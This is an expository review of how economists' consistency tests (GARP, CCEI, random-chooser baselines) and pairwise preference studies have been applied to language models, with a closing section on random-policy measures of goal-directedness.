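A budget test needs only prices and choices, so economists can give a language model the same test they give people. On simple budgets in a standard wording, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than people. Two smaller models were not always more consistent than people, but all five were far more consistent than random choosers. However, a chooser following a short rule for dividing money would also pass these tests every time, and GPT-3.5 seems to have followed something close to such a rule.

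### GPT-3.5 divides 100 points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first such test in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers prompted the model to act as a human decision maker and gave it 100 points to divide between two goods. In a typical question, each point put into asset A returned 0.8 dollars and each point put into asset B returned 0.2 dollars. The exchange rates changed at random over 25 rounds, and the researchers tested whether the 25 choices satisfied GARP.

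They collected 100 such records for each of four pairs of goods: two assets with an equal chance of paying out (risk), money today and money in a month (time), money for oneself and money for a stranger (social), and meat and tomatoes (food). They also recruited 347 Americans, about a third of whom answered the same questions in the same wording.

| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
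| GPT-3.5: satisfies GARP | 95% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| People: satisfy GARP | 61% | 79% | 52% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5: average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| People: average CCEI | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5: average Selten score | 0.279 | 0.274 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| People: average Selten score | 0.262 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.244 |

The test was demanding by the usual standard, since only 0.1% of uniform random choosers satisfied GARP. A pass therefore favors an error-free optimizer over a uniform chooser by about 1,000 to 1. The Selten scores subtract the average CCEI of random choices, which was about 0.72, so no chooser could score much above 0.28. GPT-3.5 came very close to that limit. People scored only slightly lower, even though far more of them failed GARP, because most of their violations were small.

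### A hundred runs with nearly the same answers

Chen and colleagues also ran the bootstrap, which builds synthetic subjects by mixing choices from different real subjects. The table shows how many synthetic subjects violated GARP.

| Source of the choices | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.4% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.9% | 26.3% | 26.0% | 8.5% |

The figures for GPT-3.5 are low because its runs were so alike that swapping answers between them rarely caused a contradiction. Easy budgets can't explain the low figures, because uniformly random choices and mixtures of people's choices almost always failed on budgets of the same kind.

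A pass is very weak evidence of optimization against this comparison behavior, because an error-free optimizer is only 1.09 times as likely to pass the risk test as a mixture of GPT-3.5's runs. The model's predictive success falls to 0.03 for risk and less than 0.01 for food, compared with 0.56 and 0.43 for people.

The bootstrap shows that the 100 runs are evidence about one chooser, not a hundred. GPT-3.5 wasn't necessarily less consistent than people, because a hundred copies of a perfect maximizer would have an even lower predictive success, exactly zero.

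### A rule that fits the answers

The obvious suspect is the envelope rule, which spends a fixed share of the budget on each good. Chen and colleagues provide a way to check. They fitted utility functions with two parameters: $\alpha$, the weight on the first good, and $\rho$, which measures how readily the chooser moves spending toward whichever good is cheaper. The share of the budget that such a chooser spends on the first good is

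$$s_1 = \frac{g}{(p_1/p_2)^r + g}, \qquad r = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad g = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

The envelope rule corresponds to $\rho = 0$, where prices drop out of the formula. The estimates of $\rho$ for GPT-3.5 were between 0.47 and 0.52, so its spending shares depended on prices and the envelope rule doesn't fit its choices.

Another simple rule does. The estimates of $\alpha$ were all between 0.50 and 0.52. If both parameters are exactly 0.5, then $r$ and $g$ equal 1 and the share is $p_2/(p_1+p_2)$. When a point buys $M$ units of the first good or $N$ units of the second, the prices are $1/M$ and $1/N$, and the share becomes

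$$s_1 = \frac{M}{M+N}.$$

GPT-3.5 therefore behaved roughly as if it divided its points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the question. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this rule gives 80 points to the first good and 20 to the second. Chen and colleagues print a sample answer for the social task with exactly that split, but their samples for the same rates in the time and food tasks are 75–25 and 70–30.

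A chooser that follows this rule exactly never violates GARP, because it always buys the bundle that maximizes $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$. In the risk task, where the assets are equally likely to pay, its choices also fit expected utility, so it would pass that stricter test too. Neither passing the tests nor the fitted parameters can show whether GPT-3.5 weighed the outcomes or just scaled two numbers to add up to 100.

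### The same budgets in other words

Chen and colleagues also reworded the prices. Instead of writing that 1 point returned 0.8 dollars, they wrote that 1.25 points returned 1 dollar. The budgets stayed the same, so someone who cares only about the outcomes would choose the same bundles. In another variation, the model picked from a list of 11 options on the budget line.

| Average CCEI of GPT-3.5 | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
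|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Reworded prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| List of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the social task, rewording the prices lowered the model's average to slightly below 0.72, the figure for uniform random choice. Both changes also made people less consistent, but the drop was smaller than the model's. Changing the model's persona (to an elderly or college-educated decision maker, for example) made no significant difference, and neither did raising its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

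The researchers suspect that in unfamiliar questions the model relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", or on the first or last option in a list. But no single rule of this kind can explain the low scores for reworded prices. Splitting the points evenly every time would satisfy GARP, and so would dividing them in proportion to the new numbers, which buys equal amounts of both goods. GPT-3.5 must have responded less regularly, perhaps by switching between rules.

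The rewording is good evidence that the near-perfect scores depended on the question's wording. It is weaker evidence about whether the model weighed outcomes under the original wording, since a model could weigh outcomes and still be confused by an awkward price format. But the people in the experiment handled the same format better.

### Later models and personas

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks on four newer models, again with 25 budgets and 100 runs.

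| Model | Average CCEI, risk | Average CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 0.980 | 0.994 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the two larger models, were more consistent than people on both tasks. Qwen was more consistent than people only on the social task, and Llama was less consistent than people on the risk task. Offering a list of 21 options made Llama and Qwen less consistent, as did putting all 25 questions in one prompt, but neither change had this effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. So lists don't make every language model less consistent, as they did GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues didn't test changes to the wording of the prices, which had caused GPT-3.5's worst result.

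In their standard setup, each new question came with the whole preceding conversation, including how the model had divided its points before. The model could therefore stay consistent by copying its earlier pattern, whatever that was. A person filling in a booklet can do this too, but a language model has every earlier number in its input. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would prevent such copying.

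The evidence on personas conflicts. Wang and colleagues gave the models 14 personas, defined by traits such as age, gender and occupation, and found no significant effect on consistency in any of 112 comparisons. But Andrews reports that in Wen's *Economic rationality under specialization* (2025), roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. The effect may depend on the model or the task. Andrews also cites Seror's *The moral mind(s) of large language models* (2024), which extended GARP tests to moral choices and found that models differed.

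### Portfolios and lotteries

More recent studies have tested newer models with choices between two options instead of budgets. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between portfolios in June 2026. Each question gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model answered with a single letter. The models were:

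- **Closed models:** GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (both 2024 versions), Claude 4.5 Haiku (October 2025), Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.
- **Open-weight models:** Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B (December 2025), and Qwen3 8B and 14B.

Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one. The researchers also checked whether a model that preferred portfolio A to B and B to C preferred A to C. Claude 4.5 Haiku did in 86% of cases, and every other model did in at least 95%. These are good scores, since a coin flipper's third choice would be consistent with the first two only half the time, but always taking the higher expected return would score at least as well.

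The models weren't following that rule, since all twelve gave up some return to avoid risk. Buchanan and Foster measure this with a utility function,

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $\beta$ the aversion to risk. Take a safer portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 10% and 30%. A chooser prefers the safer one if $\beta$ is above 5/875, or about 0.006. With estimates of 0.003 for Qwen3 8B and 0.007 for GPT-4o, the formula has Qwen leaning toward the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o toward the safer one.

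The scores for triples came from averages over both orders of the options, which removed a large position bias. When the two options were identical, several models put nearly all their probability on one letter, usually the first. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is harmless when the portfolios are identical. But when they are nearly equal, someone who asks only once may get an answer that depends on the order. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly every model preferred one of the original two.

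Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, studied 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 by OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and xAI. A model's choices between lotteries did not predict its advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to retrain for a new career, even after the researchers excluded models whose answers were too noisy to interpret. Its answers to survey questions about risk-taking did predict how risky its advice was. Similarly, people's survey answers predicted which advice they preferred, but their lottery choices did not. A model's consistent choices between gambles may therefore reveal little about how it handles risk elsewhere.

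### Scoring and training on violations

Andrews proposes evaluating and training AI systems with such tests, using $1 - \text{CCEI}$ as a penalty. A researcher can report the penalty on its own or add it to the model's training loss. The model should keep one role throughout a batch of questions, because its choices as a retiree need not be consistent with its choices as a student. A second model could search for budgets on which the first is likely to choose inconsistently.

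Andrews notes that the test on GPT-3.5 used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and that GARP-based training may be more effective in richer settings. The test already catches 99.9% of uniform random choosers, so a richer one could catch few more. Adding goods and budgets would give an erratic model more chances to make inconsistent choices. But it wouldn't catch a model that divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates, because that rule satisfies GARP with any number of goods.

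Another of Andrews's suggestions, describing the budgets in several ways and counting contradictions between the descriptions, could catch it. Suppose a model always divides 100 points in proportion to the two numbers in the question:

1. One question says that a point buys 0.8 kilos of meat or 0.2 kilos of tomatoes. The model spends 80 points on meat and 20 on tomatoes, and gets 64 kilos of meat and 4 of tomatoes.
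2. Another says that a kilo of meat costs 1 point and a kilo of tomatoes costs 8. The model spends about 11 points on meat and 89 on tomatoes, and gets about 11 kilos of each.

The second bundle would have cost 69 points in the first question, and the first bundle would have cost 96 points in the second, so the choices violate GARP. The model would always have passed if tested with either wording alone.

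Even on this improved test, a model gets a penalty of zero if it spends half its money on each good, however the question describes them. If training used only this penalty, that rule would be as good a solution as any sensible set of preferences. Andrews means the penalty to be used alongside other training signals.

### After a system has been trained to pass

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, raise further objections to the penalty. It could disturb training unpredictably, someone has to choose its weight, and the CCEI is very sensitive to how a test is designed. They put GARP into the training data instead. They used Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series such as sales figures and is not a language model, and trained it further on the purchases of 50,000 synthetic consumers, each of whom bought three goods on 50 occasions.

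Aguiar and Kashaev describe these synthetic consumers as utility maximizers, which is correct in the as-if sense by Afriat's theorem. But the computer that generated them didn't use a utility function. On each occasion, it picked a point on the budget at random, with every division of the money equally likely. If the purchase contradicted earlier ones, the computer discarded it and drew again, up to a set number of tries. The synthetic consumer is Becker's random consumer with the contradictions filtered out. If this is the comparison behavior, nearly every record passes, so the test has almost no power.

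The training nevertheless improved forecasts of real choices. In an experiment where 154 people each divided money among three assets on 50 budgets, only 20 satisfied GARP. The model received 35 of each person's choices and predicted the following ones. Training on the synthetic consumers reduced its error by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices.

It isn't clear that the GARP filter explains the model's performance. Every synthetic consumer spent the whole budget and tended to buy less of a good when its price rose, but random consumers do both even without the filter. The model could have learned those two patterns without learning anything about consistency. Training another copy on unfiltered random purchases would show how much the filter adds, but Aguiar and Kashaev compare their model only with the original Chronos-2 and with random guesses. They also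 suggest checking whether a trained model's forecasts satisfy GARP, but they don't report a result.

Buchanan and Foster trained a model on choices that did come from a utility function. They chose a value of $\beta$, calculated how strongly a chooser with that value would prefer each portfolio, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match those preferences. On portfolio pairs not seen in training, the model's estimated $\beta$ was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The utility function helps explain these choices because the researchers trained the model to match it. The evidence for this is the training procedure and the close match to the target. A consistency test would not be enough, since a model that had learned to imitate filtered random purchases could pass it equally well.

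Once a system has been trained to pass, uniform random choice is no longer a useful comparison, because training would have removed it. The relevant comparison is a system that has learned to avoid contradictions on questions like those in its training, which will usually pass more questions of the same kind. A pass is more informative if the questions use goods, wordings or situations that the training didn't cover, though a system that follows a general rule, such as splitting the money evenly, would still pass after many of those changes.

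## Language models choosing between pairs of outcomes

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness and saving an AI model from deletion. Some conclude that large models have developed values of their own. The largest models' choices are far too consistent to be random, but any fixed ranking would produce equally consistent choices, even one based on how a name sounds. Later studies also find that a single ranking with random noise doesn't fully describe the models' choices.

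### A utility scale for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, the strongest of which were 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model chose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they pooled the answers from both orders of the options.

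They then fitted a random utility model, which places every outcome on one scale and blurs it with noise. Outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and its own noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_x$. The predicted chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the utility gap into a probability. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers first sampled pairs at random, then focused on those whose fitted utilities were close.

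As models became more capable, the fitted scale predicted their choices better and cyclic triads became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads were cyclic, compared with 25% for coin flips.

The paper doesn't give that 25% figure, or say how well the fit would predict random choices (it would get about half of a coin flipper's held-out choices right). Its only random baseline is in the robustness checks, where Mazeika and colleagues show that a model's utilities in different languages or wordings correlate much more strongly with each other than with randomly generated utilities.

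A rate below 1% is impressive even by a stricter standard than coin flipping. Imagine a chooser with a perfect ranking who gives the wrong answer with probability $f$ on every question. A triad turns cyclic if only the top-against-bottom answer is wrong, or if only the other two are, so

$$P(\text{cycle}) = f(1-f)^2 + f^2(1-f) = f(1-f).$$

A 1% cycle rate corresponds to an error rate of about 1%. But real errors cluster on pairs of outcomes that are close in value, and 500 outcomes this varied contain many triads that are easy to rank.

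The first-listed rule can't explain the result either. Since the researchers pooled both orders, a model that always answered "A" would be recorded as choosing each outcome half the time, and choices drawn at those rates would be cyclic 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues interpret such answers as indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were 3,000 dollars and a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000, as one would expect if position mattered only when the model ranked the options about equally. Position effects also became rarer as models grew, so some of the fall in cycles with scale may come from larger models answering "A" in both orders less often, rather than from any change in how they rank outcomes.

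Another way to handle position effects is to drop the affected pairs, which can make a model look more consistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models judged pairs of summaries of 200 news articles. At most 1.7% of triads were cyclic, but this count excluded every triad in which swapping the order of the summaries changed a verdict. Swapping reversed up to 53% of verdicts. In the worst cases only 117 to 161 of 800 triads remained, while a coin flipper would be left with about 100. A quarter of the coin flipper's remaining triads would be cyclic, so the judges did rank summaries consistently in the triads that remained.

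### Films, numbers and baby names

Coin flipping is an easy standard to beat. In their August 2026 study of films, Jee and Shaw added a harder one by comparing each model with a noisy version of its own ranking.

They asked eight models which of two films they preferred, using 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. From the answers they estimated a strength $\pi_i$ for each film with the Bradley–Terry model, a random utility model in which

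$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

They then simulated choosers who followed these probabilities on the same pairs.

| Chooser | Share of triads that are cyclic |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 25.0% |
| Noisy ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 16.1–19.9% |
| The eight models | 3.8–12.7% |

By the formula above, the language models' rates correspond to a perfect ranking with 4% to 15% wrong answers. The noisy ranking's rate is high partly because Jee and Shaw chose pairs adaptively, favoring films of similar strength in later rounds, and a noisy ranking chooses between such films almost at random. But when asked the same question ten times, every language model gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time on average. The Bradley–Terry model therefore assumed more randomness than the language models showed, so a language model could have a lower rate without having an especially good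 ranking.

Published criticism is an obvious possible source of the rankings. Every model favored critically acclaimed but commercially obscure films over box-office hits that critics had ignored, in 66% to 88% of direct comparisons. A program that looked up each film's position on a critics' list would never produce a cycle. Jee and Shaw take no position on whether the models have taste. They also found that a model's ranking changed a lot with the question. Rankings from three ways of asking what the model liked correlated at about 0.85 with each other, but at only about 0.3 with a ranking of films to recommend to a general audience.

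A consistent ranking can have little to do with values. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers below 1,000, two common first names or two invented cities. All five models in the main comparison chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. Four of the five chose names that start with a vowel about three quarters of the time. A model that always chose the larger number would rank the numbers with perfect consistency, but few people would call that preference a value.

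Blumer and colleagues also used a baseline suited to this problem by simulating choosers with arbitrary but perfectly consistent rankings. The larger number won 41% to 55% of the time. Neither these choosers nor a model that favors large numbers would produce a cycle if they followed their rule exactly, so their cycle counts can't distinguish them, but a comparison of what their rankings favor can.

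### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus noise is enough to predict a model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models every pair within each of four lists of 50 items. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. They varied the wording, showed each pair in both orders and labeled the options with random letters.

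If each item has a fixed score and the same kind of independent noise blurs every item, the choice rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Let $p_{ij}$ be how often the model chooses $i$ over $j$. Then

$$p_{ik} \geq \max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) \quad \text{whenever } p_{ij},\, p_{jk} \geq \tfrac12.$$

If a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it has to pick A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 70% would fall short by 20 percentage points, even though the model still usually picks A. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triads, counting a triad with no shortfall as zero.

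A chooser with a single ranking but noisy choices will show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers scored each item by its average win rate, fitted the best rising curve from score differences to choice rates, and simulated 1,000 records from that curve. The simulated chooser therefore has one ranking and about as much noise as the real model. The real models had larger shortfalls in nearly all cases. This result also held when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

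The excess was often small. It was 1 to 3 percentage points per triad for Gemma 4 31B, depending on the task, about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B judging the car dilemmas, and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities. With 19,600 triads per list, the test can detect deviations too small to matter. The simulated chooser also uses an approximation that works best when the items' scores are close together, so some of the smallest excesses may come from the approximation.

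Failing this test rules out a wide family of models, but not the one that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. Let A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with noise (standard deviations) of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. A then beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity even though all three utilities lie on a single scale. A single scale of this kind can't produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

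The film study found the reverse. Its language models had fewer violations than its noisy ranking, including fewer violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The two results are probably compatible. Chawla and colleagues adjusted the noise to match how decisive each model was, while the Bradley–Terry model fixes the shape of the noise in advance. The film study also used larger commercial models, and films may be easier to rank than moral dilemmas.

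Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Such a mixture can produce cycles even if every ranking is consistent. If the three rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, which usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5, although one was enough for Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes.

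A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three rankings for city populations. Two of them, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third, while the main one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. It could also occur in the moral dilemmas, where there are no figures to check the answers against. It also took more than one ranking to fit people's answers to the car dilemmas, but those data pool many people who may each have had only one.

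### Ladders of improving outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found extend to new cases. If a model chooses A over B, it should also choose an improved version of A over B. Otherwise its preferences are circular, because it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

Their seven versions of each statement form a ladder, for example from a poor electricity generator to an excellent one. The middle step came from the earlier study, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the other six. GPT-5.5 then checked the 146 ladders, and 100 passed. GPT-5.5 had to put all seven steps in exactly the intended order for a ladder to pass. The check was more lenient about whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 ladders clearly passed that part, but the researchers also kept the 115 inconclusive ones unless they failed another part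 of the check.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. In the main test, they compared each step with each of the 30 unrelated statements 20 times. This gives every model 3,000 curves, one for each combination of a ladder and an unrelated statement. Each curve has seven choice rates, one for each step.

The researchers tested whether a step's position helps predict held-out choices. They fitted a regression using the step's position and the identity of the unrelated statement, and its average AUC on the held-out choices was 91.8%. AUC is the chance that the regression gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen case where the model chose the ladder statement than to one where it didn't.

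Some of the unrelated statements are much more attractive than others, so the regression can score above the 50% expected from guessing just by learning which ones are usually chosen, without any information about the ladder. To measure this, Ajayi and colleagues shuffled the step labels and fitted the regression again, which gave an average of 66.4%. The steps add about 25 points to that baseline, compared with 42 points over guessing. The effect is still large, and it was statistically significant for 95% of the combinations of model and ladder.

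The paper's main measure of coherence is stricter, since a curve passes only if it never falls. On average, 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows some of the 16 model configurations.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a detected upward trend | AUC | AUC with shuffled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| GLM-4.5, no reasoning | 79.5% | 79.1% | 94.2% | 69.8% |
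| Nemotron 3 Super, no reasoning | 71.9% | 89.6% | 89.1% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 58.6% | 66.3% | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 41.3% | 77.2% | 91.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 61.5% |
| Average of all 16 | 59.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% | 66.4% |

Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest AUC, but its shuffled baseline is also nearly the highest. The steps add only 20 points to its score, compared with 37 for Nemotron.

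### How flat curves pass

A flat curve passes the test because it never falls. For example, if a model rejects all seven versions of a generator in favor of curing a disease, its choice rate is zero at every step. Those choices are sensible, but they don't show whether the model prefers better generators. Similarly, no choice can fail a budget test in which one budget line lies inside the other.

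Ajayi and colleagues don't give a random pass rate for this measure, but a simple case is easy to work out. They report that choice rates tended to be close to 0 or 1, so imagine a chooser that ignores what a step says and either wins it outright, with probability $w$, or loses it outright. The curve passes only if all the losses come before all the wins, so

$$\text{random pass rate} = \sum_{k=0}^{7} (1-w)^{7-k}\, w^{k}.$$

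| Chance of winning each step | Random pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 1% | 94% |

When the ladder statement has a 5% chance of winning at each step, 74% of curves pass, nearly all of them because the ladder statement never wins. This random chooser would score higher than 11 of the 16 configurations without taking into account how good any outcome is. (The table is symmetric, so a 95% chance also gives 74%.) The real chance of winning varies from curve to curve, so none of these figures is the random pass rate for the whole study. That rate could be anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100%, depending on how lopsided the comparisons were.

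The paper has no separate rule for flat curves and doesn't report how many there were, but it describes Opus 4.6's average curves as "notably flat". It also includes a test for an upward trend, which a flat curve fails. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves that never fell (80.1%) and the lowest share with a detected upward trend (58.0%). At least 22% of its curves therefore never fell but had no detected upward trend, which means they were flat or nearly flat.

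If a curve had to both never fall and show a trend, Opus 4.6 with reasoning could score at most 58.0%. GLM-4.5 without reasoning would score at least 58.6% and Nemotron without reasoning at least 61.5%, because so many of their curves meet each criterion that at least those shares must meet both. Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which ranks first in the paper, would therefore drop to third place or lower.

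The same problem affects the finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. With reasoning on, the share of curves that never fall rose from 25% to 58% in GPT-5.4 Nano, and it also rose in the two larger GPT-5.4 models. But the share of curves with a detected trend dropped in all three models, so reasoning may have made their choices more orderly or just more one-sided. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the share of curves that never fall from 80% to 71%.

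The trend test separates the real models from the chooser that ignores content much better than the strict measure does. If that chooser has a 5% chance of producing a win at each step, the test would find an upward trend in about 13% of its curves, mostly when a single win falls on one of the top three steps. This rate is above the nominal 5% because the test treats 20 nearly identical answers as 20 independent ones. The real models averaged 77.2%. Compared with this chooser, predictive success on the same curves is therefore about 0.64 for the trend test and −0.14 for the strict measure.

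### What is left of the dispute over emergent values

Flat curves make the models look more coherent than they are, so correcting for them would strengthen Ajayi and colleagues' case. About 20% of Opus 4.6's curves with reasoning fell at some point. Excluding the passing curves with no detected trend raises that share to at least 26%. The models nearly always recognized the better step when they saw two steps side by side, so disagreement about which step is better can't explain most of the falls.

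The strict measure can also be too harsh. If a chooser's true rates at two neighboring steps are 50% and 60%, then with 20 independent answers at each step, the higher step will appear to do worse about a fifth of the time. This chooser fits a random utility model perfectly but would still fail on many curves. The paper's expected score of nearly 100% for a coherent model therefore applies only if the model has very little noise. The tested models had little noise of this kind because they were run at temperature 0, but small changes in wording can still change a close decision. Simulating a noisy ranking, as in the film study, would show how many falls to expect.

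Ajayi and colleagues also dispute that coherence grows with scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini had more curves that never fall than the full GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one family of models and a flat curve counts as one that never falls. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grew with scale across 23 models, though part of that trend may come from position effects that fade as models get larger.

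Their broader claim holds up in a modest form, in that large models' choices between outcomes contain a lot of stable structure and a single scale captures much of it. The ladder study also supports this, because its models responded to improvements in outcomes that the original study did not use. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple linear formula could predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. The 60% figure is more impressive if there were more options, since random answers would match half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten.

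Claims that depend on exact distances along the utility scale are less secure. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fit a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility of $N$ lives in each country and find the numbers of lives at which the two utilities are equal. If $a$ is 1 for both countries, an error of 0.7 in the difference between the two values of $b$ doubles or halves the exchange rate. If a model switches between several rankings, the exchange rate may also be an average that describes none of them.

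Whether this structure counts as a value system depends on how it affects the system's behavior outside the questionnaire. A system could make choices with hardly any cycles by following a critics' list, favoring large numbers or caring about human life. Only a concern for human life would lead it to act differently when lives were at stake, and testing for that requires observing the system when it has a goal to achieve.

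## Measuring goal pursuit against a random policy

Researchers can measure how much better a system does at a particular goal than a policy that acts at random. Several measures of goal-directedness include this comparison in their scale. They have two of the same limits as the economists' tests. The score depends on which random behavior the researcher picks, and a system that follows a fixed rule can score as well as one that weighs outcomes.

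### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by a system's preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. The system's optimization power, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}.$$

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 1/4 of the outcomes are at least that good. Reaching the best of 1,024 scores 10 bits. If random behavior makes all outcomes equally likely, the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one reached is also the rate at which random behavior would pass a test requiring a result that good. A test requiring 10 bits therefore has a random pass rate of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves that rate.

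Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some default action. The choice of default can change the result a lot, and one commenter on the post calls it "the entire problem". Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, makes ten moves left or right, and reaches some cheese ten steps to the right. If the default makes all 11 possible final positions equally likely, the mouse gets 3.5 bits. If the default is a coin flip at every move, it gets 10 bits. If the default is a mouse that picks a direction at random and keeps going, it gets 1 bit.

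A comment on Yudkowsky's post points out that optimization power measures how unlikely the result was without an optimizer, but not how likely it was with one. If any optimizer in the situation would have reached at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though random behavior would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Optimization power therefore supplies only something like the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

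The measure also requires knowing what the system prefers. After any thirty coin flips, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens the description of what happens. We use some of the evidence to infer the goal and the system's power, and the rest has to fit the resulting predictions. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is already as short as "it wants to land heads".

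### Random policies

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, applies the same idea to policies instead of outcomes. Draw a policy $\pi'$ at random from some distribution $\xi$, and find the chance that it achieves at least as much expected utility as the system's own policy $\pi$:

$$g = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,E_{\pi'}[U] \geq E_{\pi}[U]\,\right].$$

If the utility function $U$ is unknown, Kosoy suggests weighting each candidate by its simplicity and by how rarely a random policy would do as well:

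$$\text{weight of } U = \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,E_{\pi'}[U] \geq E_{\pi}[U]\,\right]},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$.

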